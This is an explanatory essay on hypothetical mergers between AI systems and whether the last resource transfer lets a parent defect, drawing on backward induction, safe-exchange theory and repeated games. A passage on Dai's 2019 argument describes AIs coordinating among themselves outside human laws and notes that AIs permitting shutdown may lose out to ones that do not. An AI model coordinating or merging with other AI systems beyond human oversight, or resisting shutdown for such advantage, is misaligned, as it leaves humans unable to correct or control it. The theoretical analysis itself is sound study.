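# Whether an AI merger has a decisive final step

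## What an AI merger is and why its last step matters

In an AI merger, which is still hypothetical, two or more AI systems with different goals replace themselves with a single system that pursues a compromise they have agreed on. The original systems are called the parents, and the system they build together, which receives their resources and authority, is called the successor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, described the idea in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. It has since become a common example of how AI systems might cooperate using few resources and without trusting each other.

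Handing over resources in a merger takes time, and one parent has to make the last transfer. That parent might do better by keeping what it still holds. If both parents foresee this, neither has much reason to make the second-to-last transfer, or the one before that, and the merger may never begin.

No AI systems have ever merged in this way, so the claims about mergers that follow are hypotheses about future systems that could own resources, strike bargains and inspect a machine while it is being built. Engineers already use the phrase "model merging" for something else. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys methods that combine the parameters of several trained networks into one network without further training. The simplest method averages the parameters. This tends to work when the models descend from the same pretrained checkpoint, because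 fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly and the midpoint between two such models still performs well. Networks trained separately from scratch have no common ordering of their internal units, so a plain average mixes unrelated features and usually performs terribly. In both cases, an engineer carries out the operation on files. The models don't bargain or give anything up, and the originals can be kept, so neither model has a last step at which to cheat.

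### Why merge at all

Suppose an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets another that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks losing everything. Even the winner uses up resources on weapons and may end up too weak to resist a third party, and a loser with nothing left to protect might destroy as much as it can. Two very capable systems might also be able to work out beforehand who would probably win, in which case fighting only wastes resources.

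The proposed alternative is a "values handshake", in which both AIs replace themselves with a successor whose values mix theirs in proportion to their strength. Suppose the AIs are contesting 100 units of resources and a war would destroy 20. If the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of taking the rest, it expects 48 units from fighting and the thumbtack AI expects 32. A successor that spends 60 units on paperclips and 40 on thumbtacks is better than war for both, at least if each values resources in proportion to their amount. A treaty dividing the territory would save the same 20 units, but some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks. A single successor can put each resource to its best use without further trading, and it can face outsiders as one power.

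Dai came at the question from the side of trade. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each lacks information that the other has. If they merge, they escape some of those costs but take on more agency costs, meaning the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue ends of their own. AIs might escape the agency costs as well. The parents would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it):

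U(successor) = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

The AIs would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the successor. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it, and Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. If that is right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt one combined goal if a trusted third party verified and enforced the agreement. The process might stall when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left. Building a successor together is appealing largely because it might not need a third party.

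*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) pointed out later that year that a weighted average won't suit every pair of AIs. Suppose one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, while another has the same goal for staples. They can't both succeed. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better odds, even if the difference were tiny, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. One later proposal is for the AIs to bargain over a lottery that sets the weights at random, which gives each a real chance of success.

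Different beliefs can cause the same trouble. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90 percent sure of its own guess, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying it. But the guesses differ, and a successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45 percent chance. It would expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 it would give up, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and stay separate. In both examples, the AIs fail to agree on terms. The last-step problem is in a way more troubling, because it threatens parents that have already found terms they both like.

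Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which argues that AIs will probably, though not certainly, coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. If so, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and people who hope those laws will also protect human property may be disappointed. This matters for safety research too, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with an AI that doesn't, which could put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage.

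Some of Dai's readers objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility function to average, and that a program that can copy itself anywhere may find it easier than a person does to break a deal and disappear. The lack of a utility function doesn't seem to rule out a merger, because two AIs could still negotiate over a successor's values. The ease of breaking a deal matters more, and how much depends on how the handover works.

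### Building the successor

An AI that promises to cooperate can show its source code to a potential partner, but the partner can't be sure that this is the code it is running. Tim Freeman proposed a way to solve this problem for two AIs, A and B. A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, A′. Both AIs watch A′ being built and see that it will run a particular program, S. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down, so B knows which program it is dealing with.

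In 2009 Dai noticed that this proof of honesty becomes a merger if A and B first agree on S and, once A′ exists, B also shuts down and hands over its resources. Dai called the technique "secure joint construction" and compared it to a court that enforces contracts, except that the AIs would need no outside judge. Dai also conjectured that it makes possible exactly the same cooperation as mutual knowledge of source code. The technique doesn't help A and B decide what to agree on, and Dai acknowledged assuming the necessary technology rather than showing how to build it.

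Spelled out, a merger of this kind has six stages:

1. Bargain. The parents settle the successor's goals and a schedule, which is the order and size of the transfers to come.
2. Build. They construct the successor somewhere that both can monitor.
3. Verify. Each parent checks that the successor will run the agreed program.
4. Transfer. The parents follow the schedule and hand over their resources. They do this by pooling, in which each gives to the successor, rather than by a swap, in which they would hand goods directly to each other.
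5. Activate. The successor comes to act on its own authority, and the parents can no longer reverse this.
6. Retire the parents. They shut down and give up whatever independent power they still have.

Informal accounts tend to cover the last three stages in one sentence, saying that the AIs transfer everything and shut down. This hides most of the difficulty. One proponent sketched a merger with gradual transfers, after which both original AIs shut down. A sceptic replied that if both are supposed to shut down at once, one of them can stay on. That AI would be defecting, which here means abandoning the schedule to keep or seize resources. Dai's readers were already disputing in 2009 whether gradual transfers help with this. The stages also need not follow the listed order, since a successor might begin to act while the parents still hold some of their resources.

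### Reasoning backward from the last step

The standard tool for problems like this is backward induction. It means working out the best move at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry quotes an eighteenth-century passage in which David Hume uses this kind of reasoning. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they helped each other. But once the first farmer's harvest is in, he has no reason to return the help, because he has nothing more to gain from his neighbour and no affection for him. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help today. Each works alone, and both lose part of their crop.

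Hume's exchange has two steps, but a three-step exchange makes it easier to see how a problem at the last step affects the first. Suppose A owns two small machines, each worth 1 to A and 2 to B. B owns one large machine, worth 2 to B and 4 to A. They agree that A will hand over a small machine, then B the large one, then A the other small one. The table shows what each has gained or lost, compared with no exchange, depending on where the exchange stops.

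| Where the exchange stops | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | −1 | 2 |
| After step 2 | 3 | 0 |
| After step 3 (complete) | 2 | 2 |

We can work out what happens by reasoning backward from step 3. At that step, A gets 2 by handing over its remaining machine and 3 by keeping it, so A keeps it. B knows this at step 2. It would finish with 0 if it handed over the large machine and 2 if it kept it, so B keeps it. At step 1, A knows B will keep the large machine. Handing over a machine would leave A with −1, and doing nothing would leave it with 0, so A does nothing and both miss a gain of 2.

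A party's temptation at a given step is what it would get by defecting there minus what it would get by completing the deal. A's temptation at step 1 is 0 − 2 = −2, B's at step 2 is 2 − 2 = 0, and A's at step 3 is 3 − 2 = 1. Only the last step tempts anyone. B would have been content to complete the deal, and holds back at step 2 only because it expects A to defect at step 3. This is unraveling, in which cooperation collapses at every step because the parties expect defection at the last one.

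Each party weighs its temptation against its exit cost, which is what it loses by defecting, whether in reputation, future trade or punishment. Suppose a defector loses 1.5. At step 3, A then gets only 1.5 by keeping its machine and 2 by handing it over, so it hands it over. B expects this and hands over the large machine, because doing so gets it 2 rather than 0.5. A can therefore safely begin. A step is decisive if some party's temptation exceeds its exit cost. Without the exit cost, only the last step of this exchange was decisive, and that was enough to stop the exchange from starting.

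### The unraveling argument

Applied to a merger, the argument goes like this:

1. There is a last step, and both parents know in advance which step it is.
2. Some parent gains by defecting at that step, because its temptation there exceeds its exit cost.
3. Each parent reasons this through, and knows that the other does too.
4. So no parent takes the first step.

The move from 3 to 4 uses the same reasoning as for the machines. A parent that expects defection at the last step won't make the transfer before it. Cooperation then ends at that earlier transfer, and the same reasoning applies to each transfer before it, back to the first.

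Premise 3 requires each parent to be rational, to believe that the other is rational, to believe that the other believes this, and so on without limit. Philosophers have wondered whether such beliefs could survive a run of cooperation. If two players have cooperated for 99 rounds out of 100, which the argument rules out, some critics think each need not still expect the other to defect in the last round. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) replies that these critics take the conditions to describe only how the players actually reason. According to the paper, the argument works if the conditions also cover how the players would reason in situations that never come about, but it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

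That last concession is little help to AI parents. Two systems that can check a successor's program as they build it are probably much closer than humans to the theory's ideal players. It would be rash for them to merge in the hope that one loses track of the reasoning, so premises 1 and 2 are the ones to test.

Premise 1 fails if the parents can arrange their transfers so that neither can identify a last one in advance, because the backward reasoning then has no fixed starting point. The argument also depends heavily on premise 2, as a small change in the payoffs shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hume's farmers with two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, where a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. If one hunter does its part on the first day, the other does best by doing the same on the second. The first hunter foresees this and sets out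 after the stag. Both pairs reason backward, but the hunters cooperate because each gains more by finishing the job than by abandoning it.

A merger might be more like the farmers' case because a parent that withholds its last resources can use all of them for its own goals, whereas the successor would use part of them for the other parent's. But that parent may have very little left to withhold by then, and the parents may have given the successor a fallback, a rule for what it does if one of them fails to transfer its share. Either could make the last parent better off if it finishes the transfer, unless some part of the handover, such as activation, can only happen all at once.

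## How large the temptation is at the last step

### Four meanings of "final step"

Any schedule with a fixed number of transfers has a last one, but a merger's "final step" can also mean the largest step, the step after which nobody can undo the merger, or the step at which some parent would do better to defect. The merger can unravel only if it has a step of this last kind, and the last transfer, the largest one or the irreversible one may not give any parent a reason to defect.

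Suppose A and B agree to merge in stages. A gives the successor its data centres, which are most of what it owns, and B then gives a similar share. Next, both parents destroy the keys with which they could take their contributions back. Finally, A hands over a warehouse of spare parts. A has little reason to withhold the data centres, even though they are its largest transfer, because B would then contribute nothing and A would lose the whole benefit of merging. Keeping the warehouse at the end may gain A less than it would lose in reputation. The dangerous step may be the destruction of the keys, which makes the merger irreversible. If A secretly kept a copy of its key, it could wait for B to destroy its own and then take the data centres back, while B's share stayed with the successor. If B could check that no copy existed, A couldn't do this, and the merger might have no step worth defecting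 on.

Size was also a poor guide in the earlier exchange of machines, where the large machine didn't tempt B and a small one stopped the exchange.

Smaller transfers should still reduce the temptation, and the hope behind gradual mergers is that the temptation won't exceed what a party would lose by leaving at any step.

### Splitting an exchange into small parts

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat, and that convincing promises can be very hard to make. For example, a kidnapper may want to release a prisoner, and the prisoner may want to promise not to inform on the kidnapper, but they may find no way to make the promise binding.

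One remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps. Suppose two people are each willing to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever contributes second has a reason to keep the money, and because both foresee this, they may never reach an agreement. If they make a series of small contributions instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small contribution, and stop as soon as the other cheats. Schelling thought that this would also remove most of the risk from the first contribution, since both people could see how much they would gain by continuing.

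The same tactic can make threats more believable. If a government threatens to end all foreign aid when the recipient misuses some of it, the recipient may not believe the threat, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid slightly for each misuse is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that the government means it. But this only works if both the offence and the punishment can be divided, and Schelling acknowledges that the parties may have to leave out any part of an act that can't be divided. If activation were such a part, this would be a problem for a merger, because the parents can't leave it out.

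Splitting the payments limits how much each side can lose at once, but the unraveling argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the two donors each make a thousand payments of $1,000, whoever pays last can still keep the final $1,000, and the other can foresee this as easily as it could foresee losing a million. Schelling's donors keep paying because they value the trust between them, and within the deal that value comes from the payments still ahead. At the last payment, none remain, so the last donor needs another reason to pay, such as its reputation with people outside the deal.

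Schelling also recommends small preliminary bargains as practice, so that each side can show it understands the value of trust. Two AIs could trade on a small scale for years before merging. They would learn something about each other, but a record of honest trade is weak evidence that either would be honest in a transfer after which they will never trade again.

### The 2009 dispute over gradual transfer

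Dai's readers had a version of this argument in 2009 while discussing secure joint construction. One commenter objected that one parent would have to give up its authority first, as when two people on the telephone agree to hang up on the count of three. Another suggested the parents could transfer their resources visibly and gradually.

The objector agreed that this might be nice but didn't think it solved the problem. If the parents could transfer any fraction of their resources without risk, they could use the same method to transfer everything at once. Otherwise, each would still risk losing something to treachery. The objector asked for a concrete protocol, and added that some resources can't be divided, such as privileges and obligations involving outside parties.

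This reply leaves out the possibility that a safeguard might be strong enough for small transfers but too weak for large ones. Suppose a parent loses 1 unit by defecting, because other AIs will trade with it less. It then has good reason to hand over an item worth 0.9, even if it gets nothing more in return, but not one worth 100. The safeguard would fail if the parents tried to transfer everything at once, but could succeed if they divided the transfer into small enough parts. But if a parent loses nothing by defecting, the objector is right, because even an item worth 0.9 is worth keeping.

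### Exchange without enforcement

Computer scientists had faced the same problem in electronic commerce. A software agent that buys goods online can receive them and then end its own process without paying, and the seller may not know whom to sue. The parties can pay an escrow company to hold the money until the goods arrive, but in the late 1990s this typically cost about 5 percent of the contract price. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) presents a way to do without the intermediary. The agents split the exchange into chunks and deliver them in turn. The sequence is safe if, at every point, each agent gains more from the rest of the exchange than from leaving with what it has received. Only some ways of dividing the goods allow a safe sequence, and the order of delivery also matters.

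Sandholm and Wang (2002), in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, asked which exchanges can be safe. In their model, an exchange is a series of states, each specifying who holds which items. At each state, a party can make the next transfer or leave with what it holds. They studied exchanges with a trusted third party, with a third party that steps in only if something goes wrong, and with no third party. The last case is closest to two AIs merging without an outside judge.

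An exchange of ordinary goods can't be safe without a third party or an exit cost, and the proof looks at the last transfer. Suppose a safe exchange exists and A makes the last transfer. By then A has received everything that B was going to give. If A keeps its last item instead of delivering it, A has that item as well as everything it received. A therefore keeps the item, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was safe.

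This proof doesn't depend on the size of the last item or the number of steps before it. So without exit costs, no way of dividing or ordering ordinary goods can keep a finite exchange from failing.

Items that are worth something to the receiver and nothing to the sender, which Sandholm and Wang call one-way items, are a weak exception. If the last item is one-way, its owner gains nothing by keeping or delivering it, so the exchange can finish, but the slightest effort or expense would be enough to stop the delivery. In practice, the owner might also demand an extra payment.

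A party can sometimes create such an item by altering its final item so that only the receiver can use it, and letting the receiver check the alteration. It could do this early in an exchange, while it still has a lot to gain. Schelling's book has a similar example, in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it militarily useless. Two AIs might do this with the last machines in their schedule. The final owner would then be indifferent between keeping and delivering them, and even a tiny loss from exiting would give it a definite reason to deliver. Even without that loss, it might have a reason to deliver if the parents were pooling, because the successor would use the machines partly for that owner's goals.

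Exit costs change the result for ordinary goods as well. Sandholm and Wang showed that an exchange with exit costs can be safe if and only if there is some path from the first state to the last along which no party's temptation ever exceeds its exit cost. Along such a path, no party gains by leaving at any state. Without one, some party would leave at some state, whichever path they chose. For a merger, this means the parents need a schedule without a decisive step.

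### How many rounds are enough

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Two parties each own goods worth 100 to themselves and 150 to the other, so a complete swap leaves each party 50 better off. Each divides its goods into n equal pieces. In each round, the first mover hands over one piece, and then the second mover does the same.

The first mover never has a reason to stop, because whenever its turn comes, the two are even and it will gain another 50/n from each remaining round.

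The second mover is in a different position, because it already holds the other's piece for that round. If it stops in round k, it keeps a piece of its own worth 100/n, and it gives up a gain of 50/n in each of the n − k rounds that remain. Its temptation is therefore

100/n − (n − k) × 50/n

The second mover is tempted only in the last two rounds. The temptation is 100/n in the last round and 50/n in the second-to-last. It is zero in the third-to-last round and negative in all earlier ones.

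| Equal rounds | Temptation in the second-to-last round | Temptation in the last round | Safe with an exit cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | No |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes |

If a party loses 0.5 by leaving early, 200 rounds are enough to remove the second mover's incentive to leave in the last round. With exactly 200 rounds, it is indifferent between leaving and finishing, and with 201, it does better by finishing. If there is no penalty for leaving, no finite number of rounds is enough, because the gain from leaving in the last of n rounds is 100/n, which is always above zero.

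A difference of one round can decide whether the parties exchange anything. With 200 rounds, they can exchange everything. With 199, the last piece is worth just over 0.5 to the second mover, which therefore keeps it. The first mover expects this and doesn't start the last round, because it would rather incur the exit cost than give away a piece worth slightly more and get nothing back. The exchange then unravels back to round 1, so the parties exchange nothing.

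Equal pieces are also wasteful. Early in the exchange, the second mover has a lot of future gain to lose, so the first mover can safely trust it with a much larger piece. Suppose the parties use 12 rounds and make each piece two-thirds the size of the one before. The first piece is worth about 34 to its owner and the last about 0.39. The second mover's temptation is then about 0.39 in every round, below the exit cost of 0.5, even though the first piece is more than eighty times as large as the last.

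With shrinking pieces, even a very small exit cost can support a large exchange. If the exit cost were 0.0005 instead of 0.5, the parties would need 200,000 rounds with equal pieces but only 29 with shrinking ones. For AIs considering a merger, whether an exit cost exists may therefore matter more than how large it is. If it is zero, shrinking pieces fail just as equal ones do, because the last piece is still worth keeping.

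Transfers may also cost something, which further limits splitting. If each delivery costs its sender 0.1, the second mover saves that amount by keeping its last piece, so its temptation in the last of n equal rounds rises to 100/n + 0.1. The parties then need 250 equal rounds, and each would spend 25 on deliveries, half of what it gains from the swap. Making the pieces smaller each round could reduce this to 14 rounds and a cost of 1.4. But if a delivery costs at least as much as exit, no schedule of ordinary goods works, however small the last piece is.

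The arithmetic also assumes that the goods divide smoothly and that a piece is worth the same whichever other pieces have already moved. The second assumption could easily be false in a merger. A data centre is worth much less without the power station that supplies it, so the temptation to keep the power station depends on who has the data centre. Researchers on unenforced exchange developed a fast algorithm that finds a safe sequence, if there is one, when the deliveries are independent of each other. They also found that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time when the deliveries are interdependent, so the search can become unmanageable as the number of items grows. AIs might be good at such searches, but there may be no safe sequence to find.

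### Players who ignore very small gains

All of this assumes that a party takes any gain left after exit costs, however small. The economist Roy Radner dropped this assumption for cartels in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). He considered an industry in which a few firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. The firms make more money if they all hold production down, but each would gain by producing a little extra. If they know when the industry will end, standard backward reasoning predicts that they won't cooperate even at the start.

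Radner assumed that firms settle for profits close to the best they could get. The result is an epsilon-equilibrium, where no firm can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing its strategy. When the industry lasts a long time compared with the number of firms, it has equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. When there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

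In the swap, ignoring small gains could replace the exit cost. If both parties ignore gains of up to 0.5, then 200 equal rounds are safe even without an exit cost. But the result depends on when a party judges whether a gain is small. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that in one version of Radner's idea, players judge the gain from the start of the game. If they care less about later payoffs, a large gain in the distant future can look tiny.

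Mailath and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players each earn 2 per period if both cooperate, and a player that defects against a cooperator earns 3. Defecting in the last period therefore gains 1. If players discount the future by 1 percent per period, that gain is worth less than 0.01 at the start of a game of 460 periods, so a player that ignores gains below a threshold ε of 0.01 could plan to cooperate throughout. But when the last period arrives, the gain is worth the full 1. Mailath and colleagues show that if players judge each gain at the moment they could take it, constant defection is the only equilibrium for any ε below 1. Making the game longer doesn't change this, because defecting in the last period still gains 1.

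Splitting a fixed stock of goods does better by this test, because with more rounds the last piece is smaller when its turn comes. Parents that knew each other's ε could choose a schedule to fit it, but no single finite schedule would work for every ε. Mailath and colleagues also prove that in any given finite game, a small enough ε gives exactly the same outcomes as ordinary backward induction, at least when players don't randomise. In the swap with 200 equal rounds, any ε below 0.5 is too small.

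By definition, an exact optimizer would take the gain. If it were unsure of the gain's size, it would still act on its best estimate, even one only slightly above zero. A real loss that the simple model leaves out could hold it back. Mailath and colleagues show that if players judge gains when they arise and don't randomise, every epsilon-equilibrium is also an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ by at most ε/2. A party that ignores a gain of 0.5 can therefore behave like an exact optimizer that faces a small loss from exiting.

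Lost trade or punishment by others is easier for merging AIs to rely on than a parent's indifference to small gains, because both parents can assess it without reading each other's code. A parent that really did ignore small gains would have trouble proving it, since the other can't easily check what code it runs, and a parent that didn't would have a reason to pretend. If two AIs have no one left to trade with or to punish them, the loss from backing out would have to come from the successor itself, or they would have to find a schedule whose last step neither can foresee.

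## Schedules that have no last step

The unraveling argument and Sandholm and Wang's proof about ordinary goods both start from the last transfer. The parents might try to avoid a foreseeable last transfer by making ever smaller transfers without end, letting chance decide when to stop, or letting resources flow continuously.

### Pieces that shrink without end

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The goods are again worth 100 to their owner and 150 to the other party, but now each party hands over the same fraction, q, of its remaining goods in every round. If q is a quarter, they swap a quarter of their goods in round 1, a quarter of the remaining three-quarters in round 2, and so on in ever smaller amounts, with some goods always left to swap.

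The first mover is never tempted, for the same reason as in the finite swap. The second mover has to compare two amounts. Suppose each party begins a round with a fraction R of its goods. If the second mover keeps its piece and the other then stops for good, it saves 100qR. If it delivers, a fraction (1 − q)R is left, and swapping all of that will eventually bring it 50(1 − q)R. R cancels out, so in every round the second mover continues if

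50(1 − q) ≥ 100q

This holds for any q up to 1/3, even if the exit cost is zero. The second mover does better by delivering when q is below 1/3, and is indifferent when q is exactly 1/3.

After 20 rounds at q = 1/3, only about 0.03 percent of the goods remain, but the whole schedule depends on that remainder. In round 20 the second mover could keep a piece worth about 0.015, and it delivers only because the rest of the schedule is worth about 0.015 to it. If either party expected the swap to end after round 20, or after any other round, the whole swap would unravel.

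This is why an endless game can't be treated as a very long finite one. In the dollar auction, bidders compete for a dollar and the loser also pays its last bid. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) argues that people spent forty years calling escalation in this auction irrational because they had applied results about finite games to an infinite one.

Waiting may also cost something. Suppose a gain one round away counts for only d times as much as a gain now, where d is the discount factor. The rest of the schedule is then worth

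50qR × [d(1 − q) + d²(1 − q)² + …] = 50qR × d(1 − q) / (1 − d(1 − q))

The second mover continues if this is at least 100qR, which works out as

q ≤ 1 − 2/(3d)

| Discount factor d | Largest safe q | Rounds to move 99 percent | Each party's gain, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.327 | 12 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0.259 | 16 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.048 | 95 | 7 |
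| 2/3 or less | None | Never | 0 |

Two AIs that could complete a round in a fraction of a second would probably lose very little by waiting, so d would be close to 1 unless something might interrupt them.

The schedule works only if the second mover believes that the first will stop for good after a missed piece. That belief can be self-fulfilling, because once each party expects nothing more from the other, neither gains by delivering. But if both parties expect nothing from each other before round 1, neither starts. An endless schedule therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

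### How close to complete an endless schedule can get

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study a general version of this problem. In each period, two players each choose a level of cooperation, which they can raise but never lower. Raising it harms the player who does so and benefits the other. Disarmament is one example, since a country may find it very hard to rebuild complex weapons after destroying them.

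Neither player can take back past cooperation, so each can punish the other only by refusing to go further. The players therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because they would have nothing left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas prove that if the players cooperate at all, their level of cooperation must keep rising forever without reaching its limit.

The limit depends on the payoffs. If costs and benefits are proportional to the amount of cooperation, the best schedule has the same form as the shrinking swap. Each round multiplies the part still to be transferred by the ratio of cost to benefit, divided by the discount factor d. In the swap that ratio is 100/150, so the multiplier is 2/(3d), as in the formula above. Cooperation gets as close to complete as the players like if d is above 2/3, but they never cooperate if d is 2/3 or lower.

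A merger is usually closer to pooling than to a swap, and Lockwood and Thomas also apply the theory to two people who contribute to a shared project. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to the parent that owns it, and the successor's use of it would be worth 0.6 to each parent. Contributing the unit leaves its owner 0.4 worse off and the other parent 0.6 better off. The ratio of loss to gain is again 2/3, so two very patient parents could contribute nearly a third of their remaining resources in each round. Parents who gain more from merging can safely merge faster. If the successor's use were worth 0.75 to each parent, they could contribute nearly two-thirds in each round.

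Cooperation is less complete when payoffs change smoothly. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player that cooperates at level c gives the other a benefit of c and bears a cost of c²/2. Full cooperation would be c = 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best schedule starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 0.8. In general, the level of cooperation in this example climbs towards the discount factor. The players stop short of full cooperation because, near that point, one more small joint step has almost no net benefit, but a player that skips its own part still saves nearly the full cost. This might not matter much to patient AIs, since with a discount factor of 0.99 their cooperation would climb towards 0.99.

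A benefit that arrives only on completion is a much bigger problem. Lockwood and Thomas also consider players who each bear a steady loss from their own cooperation. The benefit each gets from the other's cooperation jumps from 1 to 2 when that cooperation is complete. An endless schedule never completes it, so neither player gets the jump. However patient they are, their average payoff approaches 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. If a successor were useful only once it held everything, an endless schedule would lose most of the benefit of merging.

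This example assumes that completing a contribution benefits only the other player. If the last contributor also gained enough from completion, it would have a reason to finish, and the parents wouldn't need an endless schedule.

### An end that nobody can predict

A schedule can lack a known last step without going on forever. Suppose that after each round, a random device lets the swap continue with probability p. A gain in the next round is then worth p times as much as a gain now, so p replaces d in the formula. With a 10 percent chance of stopping after each round, the parties can swap about 26 percent of their remaining goods each time, and on average each hands over about 78 percent of its goods in total. The swap is certain to end eventually, but every round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another.

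*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) applies this idea to a seller who invests on a buyer's behalf. The buyer can enjoy the investment without paying for it, and no court will enforce a contract. If the seller had to invest everything before being paid, the buyer would have no reason to pay, so the seller would invest nothing. In the paper's solution, the seller invests in shrinking instalments and the buyer repays each one, with some chance after every instalment that the relationship breaks down.

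In a numerical example with a 10 percent chance of breakdown, the first instalment is 20 percent of the ideal investment and brings 70 percent of the ideal benefit. After five instalments, investment has reached 49 percent of the ideal and the benefit 91 percent. On average, the buyer and seller get 90 percent of what a perfect contract would give them, and that share approaches 100 percent as the chance of breakdown approaches zero. The early instalments bring most of the benefit because the first units of investment are the most valuable.

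Pitchford and Snyder require the instalments to have no "known, finite end". The risk of breakdown doesn't itself help, and a higher risk makes the outcome worse. Hiding the end can also be enough. Language models that played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length kept cooperating at rates of 89 to 95 percent, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concluded that the backward-induction prediction didn't apply.

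What if the end becomes more and more likely as the merger goes on? Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the chance of another period falls towards zero. For an important class of games, they find exactly how fast it can fall before cooperation becomes impossible. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restate the condition as

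Σ 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ > −∞

where δₜ is the chance of reaching period t from the one before. This is surprisingly lenient. The chance could be 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1,000, with one more zero each time, and the players could still cooperate a little. The condition fails if the number of zeros doubles each time.

The result applies to games in which players can vary their actions smoothly and the uncooperative equilibrium is wasteful. In these games, halving a small act of cooperation roughly halves the joint benefit but reduces the temptation to cheat by about three-quarters. When the chance of another round is low, players can therefore cooperate less and still trust each other. This doesn't work for the swap, because halving the amount a player could keep only halves the temptation to keep it. If the chance of another round stayed below two-thirds, no schedule for the swap would work.

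Bernheim and Dasgupta's result may therefore be more relevant to the parents' defences than to the transfer of their property. If each parent already spends what it thinks best on guarding against the other, cutting that spending slightly leaves it almost no worse off and may help the other noticeably.

Benoît and Krishna also show that players may be unable to cooperate even in a game with no last period. In one of their games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 3. The chance of another period declines towards one half but never below it. Far enough into the game, cooperating is worth about 4 in total, 2 now and about 2 in expected later gains, so a player would rather take 5. Both players know that this point will come and can reason backward from it as they would from a last period,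 so they never cooperate, however slowly the chance declines. If a defector got 4 instead of 5, they could cooperate.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives broader conditions for unraveling without a last period. In its model, the players share a prize that either of them can claim. Suppose claiming it first is always better than waiting one more period, delay eventually stops making the prize more valuable, and the remaining benefits of cooperation eventually become negligible next to the prize. Then there is some date by which the players would stop cooperating, and cooperation unravels backward from that date.

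A serious concern for pooling is that the merger could unravel even if no transfer is the last. In the shrinking swap, a defector gets only the current piece, which shrinks as fast as the gains still to come. But if a parent could seize everything the successor had received so far, the amount it could take would grow with each transfer while the remaining gains shrank.

### Continuous transfer

A steady flow of resources seems to have no steps, and so no last step to defect on. But a strategy is hard to define in continuous time. In a game with rounds, a strategy specifies what a player does next, given what has happened so far, but continuous time has no next moment, because there is always another moment between any two.

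Stinchcombe (2013), in *Continuous Time Game Theory*, shows that a rule can fail to determine what a player does. Suppose a player starts at zero and always matches the highest level it has reached so far. It could stay at zero forever, or it could stay there for an hour and then jump to any higher level. At every moment after the hour, it is matching the highest level so far, and there is no first moment at which it breaks the rule, so infinitely many outcomes fit the rule.

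With two players, there may be no outcome consistent with both players' rules. Suppose A transfers resources whenever B has just been idle and stops otherwise, while B transfers whenever A has just been transferring and stops otherwise. In a game with rounds, they cycle through four states: neither transfers, then only A, then both, then only B. Halving the length of the rounds makes the cycle run twice as fast, and however short the rounds become, it never settles into a pattern that could serve as the continuous-time outcome.

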